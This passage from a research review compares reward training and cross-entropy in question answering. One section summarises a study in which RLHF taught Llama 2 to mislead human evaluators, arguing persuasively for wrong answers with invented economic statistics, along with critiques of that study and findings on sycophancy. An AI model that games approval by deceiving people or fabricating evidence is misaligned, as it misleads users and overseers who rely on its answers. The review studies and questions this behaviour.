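Entailment and verifier scores both rose in only 3 of the 15 cases. Gemma's verifier scores fell by a negligible 0.03 or less, but LLaMA-2's fell by up to 0.36. This is partly because the preferred explanations in the training pairs had entailment scores 17 to 18 times as high as the rejected ones, but indistinguishable verifier scores. The pairs therefore taught the models much about entailment but almost nothing about clarity.

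The evidence that a model needs both the entailment and verifier scores is also weak. It comes from Qwen3 on a single subject, where training on entailment alone gave 0.142 and training on the verifier alone gave 0.137. Four versions trained on both got between 0.139 and 0.186. The supervised model they all started from had 0.196.

None of the measures is fully independent of the training. The model that scored entailment for the training pairs also scored the final results, a risk that Bao and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation can earn a high entailment score just by restating the correct option. In their showcase example, the score rises from 0.001 to 0.943 with an explanation that repeats the option almost word for word. The verifier's instruction is to give a "question rating score", so it isn't clear that it measures fluency.

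Bao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge of explanations, with 100 pairs in each comparison. It preferred a supervised LLaMA-2 model to a version trained with DPO on the verifier's scores in 69 pairs, which they attribute to a bias towards length. It preferred their Qwen3 model to its supervised starting point in 95 pairs, which they count as a success. It also preferred its own explanations to the Qwen3 model's in 95 pairs. They again attribute this to length, although a judge may also favour its own writing.

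The first comparison gives some support to the length explanation. Depending on the subject, 44% to 80% of the supervised LLaMA-2 explanations repeated a run of six words, and 44% to 69% contained web addresses, which Bao and colleagues count as invented. These faults also make it hard to call the supervised text fluent. No human reader judged any of the explanations, so we can't tell from the paper which of the three verdicts to trust.

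### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can still tell right answers from wrong ones after a model has been trained on human judgements. They used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. In their version, each question has two options, and the model picks one and argues for it. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 531 examples, then trained it with PPO.

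The experiment used two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments for QuALITY answers. The other was more general and learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the replies of two models. Afterwards, 35 paid evaluators judged answers to 250 questions. They could see the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned more for a correct verdict.

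| Reward model | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so it isolates the effect of the argument. The evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions, and with either reward model, at least 71% of them made more errors after PPO.

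The examples suggest that better writing was part of the cause. Before PPO, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot. After PPO, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Coherence and approval improved while correctness got worse, so a plot of fluency against preference would have shown the new model as better on both axes.

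These results are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, which may account for much of the effect. Of the three experiments, two on QuALITY and one on programming, they corrected one and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. In the online discussion of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a reader reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic, but the reader disagrees.

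One detail of the setup supports the critics. Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as the model's input during training but do not mention the passage. That may be shorthand, but Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, which is less than the average passage. If the model saw only part of the passage or none of it, training had little chance of making its answers more correct, and arguing more persuasively was the easiest way to earn reward. Until someone repeats both QuALITY experiments with the whole passage in the input, the percentages in the table show what can happen but are a poor estimate of how often it does.

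*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and optimising for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that such findings are mostly observational and do not clearly separate the possible causes.

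### Poor rewards, narrow references or the objective

These aims do not always conflict in reward training. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and those answers were also more faithful to a supplied text. Wu and colleagues' sentence-level rewards made answers more factual than supervised fine-tuning did. The model that Paulus and colleagues trained with a mixed loss received the highest ratings for both readability and relevance.

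Bao and colleagues conclude from their results that the conflict comes from the reward used to build the preference pairs, not from DPO. Lambert and Calandra blame the mismatch between the parts of RLHF and note that reward models usually predict at most 60% to 75% of held-out preferences.

Wen and colleagues directly tested this argument in an extra experiment. They replaced the learned reward with one that the model earned only when its chosen option was correct. Correctness went up, and evaluators accepted wrong answers much less often than after training on the learned rewards. This supports the view that a flawed reward had caused the misleading arguments. However, approval rose only slightly. The explanations earned no reward, so they were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "I'm not sure". Wen and colleagues also take the result as a sign that their training code works,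 a point that Chandna and colleagues dispute.

The loss of variety and calibration is harder to blame on the reward. In the example of the two years, the reward was accurate, but the model still became far too confident. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 sampling kept the style of summaries varied across posts, while PPO with the same reward model did not. Both results are consistent with Korbak and colleagues' point that even a perfect reward doesn't prevent collapse. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's work suggests that developers can address the problem by explicitly adding confidence to the reward, which doesn't include it by default.

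Poor reference texts can also put cross-entropy in conflict with the reward, as "The Moon" did in the toy case, but researchers have barely tested how much of the conflict in real systems comes from poor references.

Bao and colleagues come closest to a test in question answering. They retrained Gemma only on biology questions that students had rated highly, which cut the pool from 7,309 questions to 1,041. The supervised model's entailment score barely changed, from 0.212 to 0.206, while the DPO model's rose from 0.351 to 0.520. This suggests that cleaner data helped the pairwise loss but not cross-entropy. However, the filter selected good questions rather than good explanations, and Bao and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the two versions because they used different test questions.

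The reward therefore explains much of the gap between approval and correctness, while the objective narrows both answers and confidence unless another term, such as cross-entropy on varied references, opposes it. The invented runs would not detect either kind of narrowing, because readers saw one answer per question. A team that cares about narrowing should also draw ten answers to each of 50 questions at every weight and count the different answers.

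### Comparisons made on question answering

Only three of the studies covered so far compare a combined loss with at least one of its two parts on question answering. Xiong and colleagues tested it on picking spans, Pang and colleagues on multiple-choice science questions, and Zhang and colleagues on medical explanations. All three found that the combined loss did better, but none used a reward fitted to human judgements or asked people which answers they preferred.

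The studies that use human judgements on question answering did not train with the combined loss. WebGPT, GopherCite, the sentence-level system of Wu and colleagues, and the models of Wen and colleagues used cross-entropy only in the supervised stage. Kirk and colleagues also trained in stages, and their results on variety come from summaries. Only Paulus and colleagues had people rate models trained with cross-entropy alone, with the reward alone and with both, and they did so on news summaries.
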